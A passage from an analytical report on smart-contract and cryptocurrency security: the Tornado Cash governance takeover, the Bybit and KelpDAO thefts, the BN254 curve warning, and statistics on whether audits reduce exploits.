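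Code changes made after review explain less of this case than the debate suggests. Balancer warns in its audit list that its developers modified some contracts after their audits. But the list also links both 2022 reviews to version 5 of the composable pool, and Rekt reports that version 5 pools were among those still exposed during the attack because Balancer could no longer pause them. For those pools, the reviewers had examined the right contract, and it already contained the override.

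For Balancer v3, Certora agreed to review the latest code as it changed instead of one fixed version, and Certora's *Balancer V3* (2024) covers several versions from 3 August to 4 September 2024. This avoids the gap that opened in 2021, when new pools were added during and just after an audit, but it makes it harder for an outsider to tell which findings and proofs apply to the program that Balancer finally deployed.

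## Tornado Cash and Bybit: approving one thing and executing another

At Tornado Cash in May 2023 and Bybit in February 2025, the blockchain executed something different from what the approvers believed they had approved. Tornado Cash's token holders lost about $1 million and Bybit lost about $1.5 billion.

### A proposal whose code changed after the vote

Tornado Cash is a service on Ethereum that mixes many people's ether to make payments harder for outsiders to trace. Holders of its token, TORN, vote on upgrades. Organisations that vote this way are called DAOs, the term that gave the 2016 fund its name. A proposal came with a written description and the address of a contract containing the code to run if the vote passed. DSHR's Blog's *Be Careful What You Vote For* (2023) points out that voters in such systems read the description but vote on the code.

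The proposal that passed on 20 May 2023 was supposed to penalise participants who had cheated the network, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Tornado Cash DAO suffers hostile takeover*. The proposer said it was the same as an upgrade that had already passed, but it had an extra function, as The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance* (2023) reported. *SoK*, a study of attacks on DAOs by Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024), explains that this function let the contract destroy itself. After the vote, the attacker used the function, put different code at the same address, and had the governance system run that code instead.

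This was an exception to the rule that nobody can change a program on the blockchain. At the time, Ethereum let a contract delete itself if its code allowed it, and in some circumstances someone could then deploy a different contract at the same address.

The new code gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, against about 700,000 legitimate ones. With that majority the attacker took 483,000 TORN that other holders had locked up to vote, and swapped most of it for 485 ether, worth $890,000, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023). The attacker couldn't take the ether in the main mixing pools because even a majority vote couldn't change those contracts. A smaller pool on another blockchain, Gnosis Chain, held roughly 500 ether and could be upgraded. But any upgrade had to wait seven days, which gave users time to withdraw, as Blockworks'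 *Hijacker’s Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* noted.

The attacker then proposed cancelling the invented votes. The proposal passed on 26 May with 517,000 votes in favour and none against, but the result meant little. A community member quoted by Unchained said, "we don't even have a choice", and another reported that the attacker had used the invented votes to vote for the proposal.

Publishing the source would not have prevented the switch. *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process*, a 2024 study, found published source for more than 99% of the addresses that DAO proposals called. But published source shows voters only the code that is at an address when they look, and the code that created the votes had not yet been deployed there.

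However, the function that made the switch possible was in the proposal's code. Ronghui Gu, a co-founder of CertiK, told Fortune (2023) that DAOs should have outside auditors check their code, but that auditing every proposal is slow and expensive. A much quicker check might have been enough here. The proposer claimed to be repeating an earlier upgrade, so a voter could have compared the two programs line by line and asked what the one new function was for. Few people may have been looking, since holders of only about 5% of all tokens took part in an average vote across the DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues examined.

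### A transfer that handed over the wallet

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept a large reserve of ether in a *multisignature wallet*, a contract that acts only when a set number of key holders have signed. Bybit required at least three. Another organisation, Safe, supplied the wallet's software and ran the website where signers viewed and approved transactions. The wallet was a proxy, meaning that it held the money but ran code stored in a second contract.

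On 21 February 2025 the signers approved what looked like a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), written for the security company NCC Group, explains that the signed data moved no money and instead replaced the address of the second contract with that of a contract the attackers had written. This gave the attackers control of the wallet, and they then took 401,347 ether and other tokens.

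The signers' screens were wrong because the attackers had altered the script that Safe's website sent to browsers. They had gained access by taking over a Safe developer's laptop on 4 February, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). The altered script targeted Bybit's wallet, and the website worked normally for everyone else. The FBI, in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), attributed the theft to North Korean hackers it calls TraderTraitor.

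A week after the theft, the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) published a statement in which the wallet's developers said that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in Safe's contracts or in the source code of its website. The attackers had instead changed the copy of the website that browsers received, so a review of the source would have covered a different program from the one Bybit's signers were using. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* points out that a conventional audit covers neither the hosting of a website nor the habits of the people who sign.

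Bybit (2025) said that the break-in at Safe had allowed the attacker to "totally deceive signers". Rivas and colleagues partly blame the signers, who they say trusted the website and did not check the messages carefully. A signer's key often sits on a *hardware wallet*, a small device that can display what it is about to sign. Rivas and colleagues compared the genuine and altered requests on such a device and found visible differences. The most important was a number that would make Bybit's wallet contract run another contract's code with the wallet contract's own powers instead of making an ordinary payment.

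That would have been a poor final safeguard. Most of the other data was unreadable, and some devices could not have displayed the message's fields at all. Bybit had also signed a legitimate request with the same number in January, so a signer who noticed the number might still have thought it normal. Requiring three signatures did not help much either, because all the signers relied on the same website.

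The same danger had appeared earlier in Tally, a website for voting in DAOs, where a bug turned votes against proposals into votes in favour from April to August 2021. Feichtinger and colleagues say it went unnoticed because the site didn't show transaction data in a form users could easily understand. They found no evidence that the bug had significantly affected any result.

### Tying approval to exact content

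The two cases broke at different points.

| | Tornado Cash | Bybit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What approvers believed | The upgrade matched an earlier one | They were making a routine transfer |
| What their approval covered | Whatever code was at an address | The exact data they signed |
| What ran | New code at that address | The exact data they signed |
| Missing link | Between the address and the code | Between the screen and the data |

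A *cryptographic hash* could have supplied the link that Tornado Cash lacked. It is a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data. Any change to the data gives a different fingerprint, and finding other data with the same one is practically impossible. If the holders had voted on a hash, the governance contract could have calculated it again immediately before execution and applied this rule:

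run only if hash(code now at the address, inputs) = hash approved

The replacement code would have failed the check. But the hash has to cover everything that can affect what the code does. If an approved program takes its instructions from a second contract, an attacker can leave the first unchanged and replace the second. The result may also depend on facts unknown at the time of the vote. *Mind the Gap* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment whose size depends on an oracle's price at the moment of execution. A hash of the code and inputs would match the approved hash at any price.

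Bybit already had this protection. Each signature was tied to the exact data, and the wallet checked the signatures against that data before acting on it. The wallet executed exactly what the signers had signed, but this didn't help because they hadn't known what they were signing.

European payment rules address part of this problem with a requirement called *dynamic linking*. The code a customer uses to authorise a payment must be specific to the amount and the payee, and must stop working if either changes. In *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise*, Syed, Khan and Akrama (2026) propose a stricter rule for exchanges. The customer confirms the details through a separate service. Independent signers then work out what the proposed transaction would do and compare that with the customer's instruction. They do not sign if there is any part of the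 transaction they cannot interpret. Approval for an ordinary payment can never authorise a change to the wallet's code, even one that moves no money.

That last rule would have stopped the Bybit theft if the signers had enforced it on machines that did not depend on Safe's website. There is still little evidence that the whole scheme works. In a test, a prototype rejected all 1,200 bad requests and accepted all 3,000 good ones, but the requests were simplified records with the recipient and amount already in labelled fields. The prototype did not have to interpret real transactions, which was the hard part for Bybit's signers.

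### Independent display

The most direct remedy for Bybit's problem is a second device that decodes the data independently of the website that prepared it. After the theft, Safe promised to lead an industry-wide effort to make transactions easier to verify.

Current wallets vary in how much they can show. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) rates ordinary Ethereum transactions as only partly readable and notes that one older signing method accepts any string of bytes. Bybit's signers used a newer standard designed to be readable. It can label the outer fields of a message, but it does not translate the instructions for another contract that one of those fields may contain. Rivas and colleagues would have given Bybit a simpler wallet that could only make transfers. The device could then have displayed everything in plain words, and the wallet could not have run a stranger's code. This is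 probably better than a more sophisticated display, at least for a wallet that mostly makes one kind of payment.

Even when a wallet displays a transaction correctly, the person reading it has to know what to expect. *Signed but Unbound* (2026), a study of payments made by AI shopping agents, compared two requests that were identical except for the recipient, which was the merchant in one and an intermediary contract in the other. The wallet program MetaMask displayed the correct address each time, but a buyer would still have to know which address was the merchant's.

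Independent display would have helped Tornado Cash's voters little, because it would have shown them the right address and the code that was there during the vote. At most, the self-destruct function would have been a clue that the code could later be replaced.

It also cannot protect a system in which software does the signing. In October 2026 Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $6.3 billion, more than four times as much as Bybit. Binance found that the attackers had used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against its wallet-signing service (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). TRM Labs attributed the theft to TraderTraitor "with high confidence" (Matthews, 2026, *World’s biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack*). The FBI made the same attribution, which North Korea denies. Syed and colleagues had this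 type of attack in mind, though they do not claim their scheme would have prevented the theft.

### Simulation and delay

*Simulating* a transaction means running it on a private copy of the blockchain to see what changes. A simulation run before Bybit's signers approved the data would have shown that the transaction moved no ether and that the wallet's instructions now came from an unfamiliar contract. It would have had to run on a system the attackers did not control, since an altered website could display a false result as easily as a false transfer. It would also have had to report more than balance changes, because the signed transaction changed no balances.

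Cai and colleagues built a system that simulates DAO proposals while voting is still open. A language model then looks for a passage in the proposal's description that justifies each simulated action. This worked much better than asking the model whether the description and the actions matched overall, which missed many mismatches. The system could reproduce 89.3% of the executed proposals in the data. In tests it caught 98.3% of mismatches, and 81.7% of its warnings were correct. Among more than 10,000 executed proposals, the researchers identified 69 that looked clearly malicious, and the projects have confirmed nine of them.

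For Tornado Cash, the timing of a simulation would have mattered more than its accuracy. A simulation during the vote would have run the original code and missed the 1.2 million new votes. A simulation after the attacker replaced the code would have revealed them, but the attacker chose when to replace it. Simulation therefore needs a hash or similar guarantee that the code will not change before execution.

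If the code can still change during a delay before execution, an attacker can wait until the delay is almost over and then change it. At Bybit, the signed data was already fixed, so a delay could have given staff time to decode it on another system and cancel the transaction.

That time helps only if somebody uses it to check the proposal. In 2023, an attacker submitted more than 20 pointless proposals over two months to the DAO of Synthetify, an exchange on Solana, and nobody else voted on any of them. The attacker then submitted a proposal containing malicious code, and it passed unopposed after a seven-day vote, according to Feichtinger and colleagues.

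Noticing a dangerous proposal is not enough either if nobody can cancel it. In July 2024, members of Compound's DAO flagged a proposal to move 499,000 of its tokens to a contract outside the DAO's control. The proposal passed after a final vote eight minutes before the deadline, and nobody at Compound could veto it, according to *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026). A later proposal sought to create a role with veto power.

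## KelpDAO, 2026: sound contracts that trusted something outside them

Bybit's signers relied on a website to show them what they were approving. Many contracts similarly rely on outside sources, such as the price oracles that lending contracts use. On 18 April 2026 an attacker took 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, from KelpDAO, a service that issues rsETH to people who stake ether through it. The contract that paid out the tokens worked as designed, but it was acting on a correctly signed message about a transfer that never happened.

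### How a bridge decides when to pay

Kelp let people use rsETH on other blockchains through a *bridge*. *Attack Patterns in Cross-chain Bridges* (Samiha, Rahman and Mukta, 2026) describes how such a bridge works. To send tokens out, a user locks them in a contract on the first blockchain, and the bridge creates the same number of substitutes on the second. To bring them back, the user destroys the substitutes and the bridge releases the originals.

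If L is the number of tokens locked on Ethereum and M₁ to Mₙ are the substitutes on n other blockchains, the bridge should always satisfy

L ≥ M₁ + M₂ + … + Mₙ

A release lowers L, so it is safe only if somebody has destroyed the same number of substitutes elsewhere. The contract on Ethereum can read L but none of the other numbers, so it depends on a report of what happened on the other blockchain.

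Kelp's bridge used a messaging system made by the company LayerZero, in which outside services called *verifiers* do this reporting. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) explains that a verifier's servers read the first blockchain, wait until a transaction is final and sign a message about it. The owner of each application decides which verifiers must sign. In outline, the releasing code looks like this:

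```
function release(Message memory m, Signature[] memory sigs) external {
    require(m.sender == registeredSender);           // from Kelp's own contract
    require(allSigned(m, sigs, requiredVerifiers));  // every listed verifier signed
    require(!used[m.id]);                            // not paid before
    used[m.id] = true;
    token.transfer(m.recipient, m.amount);
}
```

The real checks are spread over several contracts, but the list of required verifiers is still stored data that the owner can change without changing the code. Kelp's list for this route contained only LayerZero's own verifier.

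Someone could have proved that this contract pays only for messages that every listed verifier has signed, and this property held throughout the theft. Proving that L covers the substitutes also requires assuming that the verifiers sign only for transfers that took place.

### The attack on the verifier

On 6 March the attacker tricked a LayerZero developer into copying a malicious code repository. Malware on the developer's laptop collected login credentials for the cloud service where LayerZero ran its *nodes*, servers that answer queries about a blockchain. Shortly before the theft, the attacker altered two of these nodes while they were running, so that they sent false answers to the verifier and correct ones to LayerZero's monitoring tools.

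The verifier also used nodes run by an outside provider. On 18 April the attacker flooded those outside nodes with traffic, and the verifier fell back on the two altered nodes. About an hour later the attacker had the signed message and the rsETH. LayerZero's investigators attributed the attack to TraderTraitor, the group the FBI had blamed for the Bybit theft.

LayerZero listed the defences and how each performed:

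| Defence | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Number of verifiers required | Failed, because there was no second verifier to disagree |
| Waiting until the transaction is final | Useless, because the attacker had invented a final transaction |
| Protection of the signing keys | Held |
| Protection of the verifier's servers and data | Failed |
| Signature check on Ethereum | Held |

As at Bybit, the attacker didn't need to steal a signing key, because false information was enough to get a genuine signature.

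The attacker then used the stolen rsETH as collateral to borrow other assets from the lender Aave. According to The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026), this left Aave with an estimated $124 million to $230 million of bad debt. A joint recovery effort had raised more than $300 million by 9 May.

### Who chose a single verifier

The day after the theft, LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) blamed Kelp. LayerZero said that it had consistently recommended several verifiers, that Kelp had chosen one anyway, and that its own system had worked "exactly as intended". Kelp replied on 20 April that a single verifier was LayerZero's documented default. Unchained reported that, according to Kelp, nobody at LayerZero had recommended a change through the communications channel the two teams had shared since January 2024.

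CoinDesk's *Kelp claims that LayerZero approved the setup it blamed for $292 million* (2026) describes a 5 May memo in which Kelp said that LayerZero's staff had reviewed the settings in eight discussions over two and a half years without warning of any danger. In one screenshot, which CoinDesk could not authenticate, a LayerZero employee wrote "No problem on using defaults either". Kelp also pointed to LayerZero's quickstart guide and sample configuration, which showed LayerZero's verifier as the only required one.

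LayerZero answered that the defaults on almost all routes used several verifiers. It said that where a template showed only one, that verifier was a dummy that rejects every message until the developer picks a real one. It also said that Kelp had started with several verifiers and then "manually downgraded". In its report of 18 May, LayerZero said that the application's owner had changed the requirement from two verifiers to one.

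LayerZero probably has the better case on who made the change. Its claim is specific, and Kelp could disprove it from the blockchain's records if it were false. According to a summary by the news site The Defiant, Kelp replied that LayerZero approved the configuration, which does not contradict LayerZero's claim.

LayerZero shares the responsibility, because its verifier kept signing for a route that had no other verifier. On 8 May, LayerZero called this a mistake for high-value transfers and admitted, "We didn't police what our DVN was securing" (DVN is its name for a verifier). Its verifier now refuses to sign for any route where it is the only required verifier. LayerZero made this change in its own service, without altering any contract, so an application can still rely on a single verifier from another company.

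The setting was public, but it would not have stood out, because many other applications used it too. CoinDesk cites an analysis that found 47% of about 2,665 active LayerZero applications used a single verifier.

OpenZeppelin wrote that Kelp's choice of verifiers was outside the scope of every code review and audit Kelp had commissioned. Sujith Somraaj, a security researcher who had previously audited LayerZero, said that LayerZero had rejected a bounty report describing the same attack pattern. LayerZero's bounty programme excluded faults in an application's own settings because, it explained, anyone could otherwise make themselves the only verifier of their own application and claim a reward for forging a message. That rule is sensible for a bounty, but it meant that neither the auditors nor the bounty hunters had a reason to check Kelp's list of verifiers.

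### Modelling the whole system

Two days after the theft, the formal verification company Runtime Verification published *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026), which argues that a team should write down everyone its system trusts, what the system should guarantee, and how each guarantee could fail if a trusted party were compromised. Kelp's team would have listed the verifier and seen that a compromised verifier could forge any message, that one message could empty the bridge, and that an attacker could borrow against the stolen tokens almost at once. The team could then have added verifiers or limited how much could leave the bridge.

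Such a model depends on what it assumes about the verifiers. If n verifiers must all sign and an attacker controls f of them, a forged message goes through only when f = n. The bridge is therefore safe only on the assumption that

f < n

Relying on one verifier means assuming that nobody will ever compromise it. Writing that assumption down might have made Kelp reconsider. But a modeller who assumed the verifier was honest would have proved the bridge safe. One level down, LayerZero had similarly designed its signing service on the assumption that the nodes were honest.

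Adding a second verifier helps only if an attacker has to compromise it separately. Suppose each verifier has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year. If the two are independent, the chance that both are compromised is 0.01%. If both get their data from one provider with a 0.5% chance of being compromised, the chance is at least 0.5%, or fifty times as high. A contract can't check whether two verifiers share a provider, even though it can check that their addresses differ.

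Kelp raised a question of this sort in its memo, alleging that LayerZero's verifier and one run by another company, Nethermind, shared many administrator addresses. CoinDesk had not verified this. According to LayerZero, administrators can only deliver signed messages and cannot forge them. If so, shared administrators would not be enough for an attack, but they would be a reason to ask what else the two verifiers shared.

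The modeller also has to decide how much detail to include, because anything left out is in effect assumed to be safe. A model that treated LayerZero's verifier as a single part that either works or fails would have exposed Kelp's weakness. To show how the verifier could fail, the model would have needed to include the nodes, the rule for falling back on them and the developers' access to the cloud.

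Runtime Verification sells this kind of modelling, but its argument is sound. Still, Kelp could have avoided this loss without a formal model by following a rule to use at least two independent verifiers, which would have taken much less work. LayerZero says its checklist for new applications already covered the choice of verifiers. A model is more useful for dangers that nobody has put on a checklist yet.

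### A mathematical assumption that failed

On 6 December 2026 Justin Drake and Antonio Sanso, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation, published *A security warning about the BN254 curve*. They wrote that BN254 "should now be treated as insecure", even against ordinary computers, according to CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026). Tornado Cash, the mixing service from the previous section, depends on the curve.

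Someone who deposits ether in Tornado Cash keeps a secret note. To withdraw, they send the contract a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that they know the secret for one of the deposits without revealing which one. The contract checks the proof with calculations on BN254, an *elliptic curve*, which is a set of points that can be added together by a fixed rule. Adding a point P to itself k times gives another point:

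Q = kP

A computer can calculate Q quickly even when k is enormous, but finding k from P and Q is supposed to take impossibly long. Anyone who could find k could forge a proof and withdraw ether they had never deposited.

Cryptographers measure this difficulty in bits, where 128 bits means about 2¹²⁸ steps of work. Many developers adopted BN254 as a 128-bit curve. Researchers later found a better attack, and *Pairing-Friendly Curves* (2026), a draft technical specification from September, puts the curve at no more than 100 bits. An attack at 100 bits takes about 270 million times less work than one at 128 bits, but still far too much to be practical.

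At least one auditor had reported this. Zellic's *BN254 security level*, part of an audit of the Singularity project, estimated the curve's strength at about 102 bits. Zellic saw no direct risk at the time but warned that further research could weaken the curve, and noted that the cryptocurrency Zcash had switched to another one for this reason. Ethereum developers had a practical reason to stay with BN254, since for years it was the only curve of its type that Ethereum supported with built-in functions.

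According to White, who runs the website Web3 Is Going Just Great, the published warning did not explain the weakness or the cost of an attack. Drake separately wrote of a "material chance" that one forged proof could drain Tornado Cash, at a computing cost far below the sum it held. The first reports described no actual attack. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) adds that the Foundation considered Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets safe.

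White estimated that about $491 million was exposed in Tornado Cash, along with $87 million in Railgun and $9 million in Privacy Pools, which are also privacy services. CoinLab, citing The Block, gave about $444 million for Tornado Cash's four pools and $100 million for Railgun.

Nobody can change Tornado Cash's main contracts. In 2023 this protected the pools from the attacker who won control of the votes, but now it meant nobody could replace the curve, so the Foundation could only advise users to withdraw calmly over the coming weeks. Even a correct proof that only depositors could withdraw money would have assumed that forging was infeasible, and would have offered no protection once that assumption failed.

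### What a reader of the code could have listed

These two cases cover four kinds of thing that a contract can depend on outside its text.

| Dependency | Example | What the code and blockchain show | What they leave out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keys | The account that could change Kelp's verifiers | Its address and powers, and that a single key controls it | Who holds the key and how well they protect it |
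| Settings | One required verifier | The current value and earlier changes | Why the owner chose it |
| Operators | LayerZero's verifier | Its address, and that its signature is enough | Its servers, suppliers and staff |
| Mathematical assumptions | BN254 | Which curve the program uses | How hard the curve is to break |

A careful reader could therefore have listed at least one item of every kind, though Kelp's settings required querying the blockchain as well as reading the source. But they could not have discovered that LayerZero's verifier would fall back on two nodes inside a single company.

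In *Lessons Not Learned*, Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand (2026) studied 29 bridge attacks from 2021 to July 2026 in which the code did what its developers wrote it to do. In 21 of them, including Kelp's, the weakness was visible beforehand in data on the blockchain. In the other eight, the weakness was off the blockchain. The researchers based their criteria on these same attacks, so the result is better evidence that the information was available than that a reviewer would have recognised the danger.

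Their method for assessing a bridge has 26 scored questions, and their software can answer 17 of them from the blockchain. The other nine, such as how many data sources a verifier consults, need other evidence. Four additional questions, which are not scored, cover broken cryptography. One is whether an attacker could release funds or change the code if a mathematical assumption behind the keys failed.

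A list of this kind also goes out of date. If LayerZero's version of events is right, somebody who checked Kelp's setting early enough would have found two verifiers and correctly approved it. But the account that could change the setting had only one key, so anyone who stole it could have removed a verifier at any time. Ahmadvand and colleagues found that attackers often make such changes just before they strike. At DIMO, another project with a bridge, the theft came 24 seconds after a malicious upgrade.

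## How often audited contracts are exploited, and through what

The thefts described so far were unusually large or revealing, so they are a poor guide to what normally goes wrong. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, by Stefan Beyer of the audit company Oak Security, compares 23,818 findings that 22 audit companies published with 218 attacks from the archive of the news site Rekt. The attacks cost about $7.76 billion, and both sets run from January 2022 to March 2026.

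### What auditors report and what causes losses

| Cause | Attacks | Loss ($ million) | Share of losses | Share of audit findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stolen private keys | 45 | 1,894 | 24.4% | Negligible |
| Phishing and similar deception | 12 | 1,511 | 19.5% | Negligible |
| Access control | 30 | 994 | 12.8% | 9.8% |
| Price manipulation | 43 | 666 | 8.6% | 4.3% |
| Bridge faults | 4 | 593 | 7.6% | 3.7% |
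| Forged or reused signatures | 2 | 516 | 6.6% | 3.3% |
| Errors in business logic | 37 | 298 | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| Arithmetic | 7 | 288 | 3.7% | 5.4% |
| Flash loans | 5 | 266 | 3.4% | Not listed |
| Reentrancy | 14 | 256 | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| Compromised software suppliers | 7 | 243 | 3.1% | Negligible |
| Attacks on voting | 5 | 206 | 2.7% | Not listed |

Stolen keys and phishing caused 44% of the losses but hardly appear in audit reports, because neither is visible in source code. They made up a smaller share of the attacks, 57 of 218. Price manipulation, logic errors and faulty access control (code that lets the wrong person use a function) made up 110, so in about half of the attacks the code contained something a reviewer could have questioned.

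Logic errors are the most common audit finding but caused only 3.8% of losses. Audit reports list faults that auditors caught, while losses come from faults that attackers exploited, and Beyer acknowledges that these are different populations. If auditors found every logic error and developers fixed them all, logic errors would still be common in audit reports but cause no losses. The low share of losses therefore doesn't show that auditors waste their time on harmless faults.

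Some of Beyer's labels are debatable. Beyer lists Euler as a flash loan attack, although the fault was a missing solvency check. Ronin, a bridge that lost $624 million in 2022, is a bigger problem. Beyer attributes that theft to compromised keys, but the table gives only $502 million for all 2022 losses from compromised keys, phishing, attacks through suppliers and voting attacks combined, so it must count Ronin under another cause. Moving Ronin into this group would raise the group's share of losses over the whole period from 49.6% to about 58%.

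### Attacks on audited protocols

Researchers usually count *protocols*, which are whole projects that may run on one contract or thousands. Of the 218 attacks Beyer counted, 105 hit protocols with at least one public audit. Those 105 attacks caused about $4.3 billion in losses, 55% of the total.

Bybit accounts for a third of that sum. It counts as audited because its wallet contract had an audit, although the website attackers used to deceive its signers had not been audited. Without Bybit, audited protocols' share of the losses falls from 55% to 45%. Bybit affects the 2025 figures even more. Only 17 of that year's 59 attacks hit audited protocols, but those 17, including Bybit, caused $1.67 billion of the $2.36 billion in losses.

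Attackers can also get into an audited protocol through something the auditors never saw. Beyer lists the twelve largest losses at audited protocols and puts nine of them outside the scope of a normal audit, though the listed causes support only eight. Beyer also suggests that where the flaw was in the contract itself, the auditors had not covered the vulnerable version or path, but at Euler, Sherlock reviewed the flawed function and missed the flaw. Beyer works for an audit company, and so has an interest in finding that audits failed mainly because they were too narrow.

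*The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* tests the same explanation more directly. Its researchers looked for every public audit report on the victims of 135 attacks in the first half of 2026 and compared each report's scope with the attacker's route. They found earlier audits for 68 of the victims:

| Attacker's route | Attacks | Share of losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside every audit's scope | 46 | 94.4% |
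| Inside at least one audit's scope | 20 | 4.9% |
| Unclear | 2 | 0.7% |

Most of the money in the first row came from two thefts, from KelpDAO and the exchange Drift. Without them, the share of losses outside audit scope falls to 72.1%. The company behind the dataset sells reviews that look beyond the agreed files, and only one person classified each case. The result still supports Beyer's main point, but in the 20 attacks in the second row, nearly three in ten cases, auditors had probably looked at the relevant code and the attack still worked. The closest audit in those cases was between 3 and 56 months old, with a median of 18 months.

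### The totals for 2026

Immunefi, which runs bounty programmes and audit competitions, counted $8.84 billion in losses from 377 incidents by the end of November 2026, according to Basis Desk's *Crypto Hacks Nearly Triple in 2026 as AI Accelerates Flaws* (2026). Breaches of infrastructure and private keys made up $7.3 billion of this, or 83%.

A single theft again dominates the year's losses. Binance lost about $6.3 billion in October, and CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026) reports that PeckShield counted $6.48 billion in losses that month and $268.8 million in November. If Immunefi counted the Binance theft under infrastructure and keys, as seems likely, that category's share of the remaining $2.5 billion would be only about 40%. The category's share can also be high in a month without such a theft. Rivas's *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (2026) reports that eleven wallet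 breaches caused $207.6 million of the $268.2 million in losses that CertiK counted for November.

The typical theft is much smaller than these. Immunefi counted 425 hacks totaling $11.9 billion in losses from 2021 to 2025, an average of $28 million, but the median was about $2.2 million, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks average $25 million as largest exploits skew industry losses*.

Trends by cause are unreliable for the same reason. Immunefi found that bridges accounted for 73% of losses in decentralised finance (lending, trading and similar services run by contracts) in 2022 and 3% in 2025, and credited the fall to better verification and more independent validators (FXStreet, 2026). But KelpDAO's bridge then lost $292 million in April 2026.

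The companies that track thefts also disagree about what to include. For the first half of 2026, Immunefi counted about $972 million in losses from 207 incidents, its highest incident count ever, according to The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026). The ack3 researchers counted $940 million from 135 incidents. The security company Blockaid put the losses above $1 billion, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026*. Beosin's *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report* implies a total of about $1.39 billion, but a contract audit could not have prevented the $282 million that somebody got by tricking one wealthy holder or the $150 million in deposits that an exchange's operators stole, both of which Beosin includes.

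### Why the share of victims with audits says little

In 2022 the blockchain security company AnChain reported that 92% of hacked contracts had been audited. This is weak evidence against audits unless one also knows what share of all contracts had been audited.

In this invented example, attackers hack 50 of 1,000 contracts, 46 with an audit and 4 without. The audited share of hacked contracts therefore matches AnChain's 92% in every row of this table, however many of the 1,000 contracts were audited.

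| Contracts with an audit | Audited contracts hacked | Other contracts hacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 460 | 46 of 460 (10%) | 4 of 540 (0.7%) |
| 920 | 46 of 920 (5%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| 980 | 46 of 980 (4.7%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |

In the first row, attackers hack audited contracts over 13 times as often as the others. In the second there is no difference, and in the third audited contracts have less than a quarter of the risk. If h is the share of hacked contracts that had an audit and a is the share of all contracts that had one, then

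risk with an audit ÷ risk without = [h ÷ (1 − h)] ÷ [a ÷ (1 − a)]

*Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring the share of all protocols that are audited. It matched nearly 10,000 audit reports to 4,108 protocols launched between January 2020 and January 2025, and found that about 46% had hired an auditor before launch. In Beyer's data, 48% of victims had been audited. Together, these figures would make audited protocols about 1.1 times as likely to be exploited as the rest. This is only a rough check, because Beyer's victims include exchanges such as Bybit, and Beyer counts any audit before the attack, including audits after launch.

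### Whether audits predict fewer hacks

Even a correct ratio would not show the effect of audits, because protocols choose whether to be audited. Landsman and colleagues found that a protocol was more likely to hire an auditor if it relied on oracles, ran on several blockchains or attracted large deposits early. Each of these traits could also make a protocol easier or more profitable to attack. Audited protocols suffered more hacks in the raw data. The researchers compare this with police stations, which are more common where there is more crime but do not cause it.

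The researchers first dealt with the problem by *matching*. They used each protocol's features to estimate how likely it was to get an audit, then compared audited protocols with unaudited ones that had been about equally likely to get one. The difference in hacks was no longer statistically significant. But matching can only balance the features that researchers have measured. A team might hire an auditor because it knows its code is shaky, and the data would not show that.

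Their second method used an *instrument*, an outside event that led some protocols to get audits for reasons unrelated to their own risk. In August 2022, the FBI advised investors to check whether a protocol had an independent audit. Landsman and colleagues expected the advice to matter most for protocols governed by their token holders, who could demand an audit. The share of these protocols with an audit rose by about 11 percentage points more than the share of other protocols. If audits prevented hacks, hacks should also have fallen in this group, but the researchers found no significant change.

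This is weaker evidence against audits than it may seem. Only about 200 of the protocols were ever hacked, and the study counts any hack of a protocol, even one that bypassed the audited code. Suppose a third of hacks exploit code that an audit would cover, and an audit prevents half of those. Audits would then reduce the total number of hacks by only a sixth, and a study with 200 hacked protocols could easily miss a benefit that small.

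The results for different kinds of auditor are harder to interpret. Landsman and colleagues report fewer hacks among protocols that used "top-tier" auditors, which they define by market share rather than quality. The difference was not significant under one statistical correction for the choice of auditor, but two instrumental-variable analyses showed a benefit. One used the blockchains each protocol ran on, and the other used the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The researchers argue that ChatGPT let teams with public code repositories check more of their own code, which made them less willing to pay for an expensive auditor.

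The ChatGPT instrument has serious problems. It is valid only if ChatGPT affected hacks solely through the choice of auditor, but a team that checks its code better with ChatGPT should suffer fewer hacks whichever auditor it hires. The researchers also use ChatGPT's release to estimate the effect of bounty programmes, which became more common afterwards, so a change in hacks could have come from the choice of auditor or from the bounties.

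The estimates also look too large. The coefficient for top-tier auditors is −1.71. If the model is linear, as the published equation suggests, a top-tier audit lowers the chance of a hack by 171 percentage points, which is impossible. The estimated reduction for bounty programmes is 28 points, although only 4% of protocols were hacked in their first six months. Bounties may well help, but these numbers do not reliably measure how much.

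Immunefi, which sells audit competitions, found an average of 6.2 serious faults per competition and 1.5 per audit by a leading company, according to The Block's *Crypto lost $110 million to hacks in July* (2026). These figures favour open competition among reviewers, but the comparison would be fair only if both groups had reviewed equally faulty code. The number of faults found also doesn't measure how many remain.

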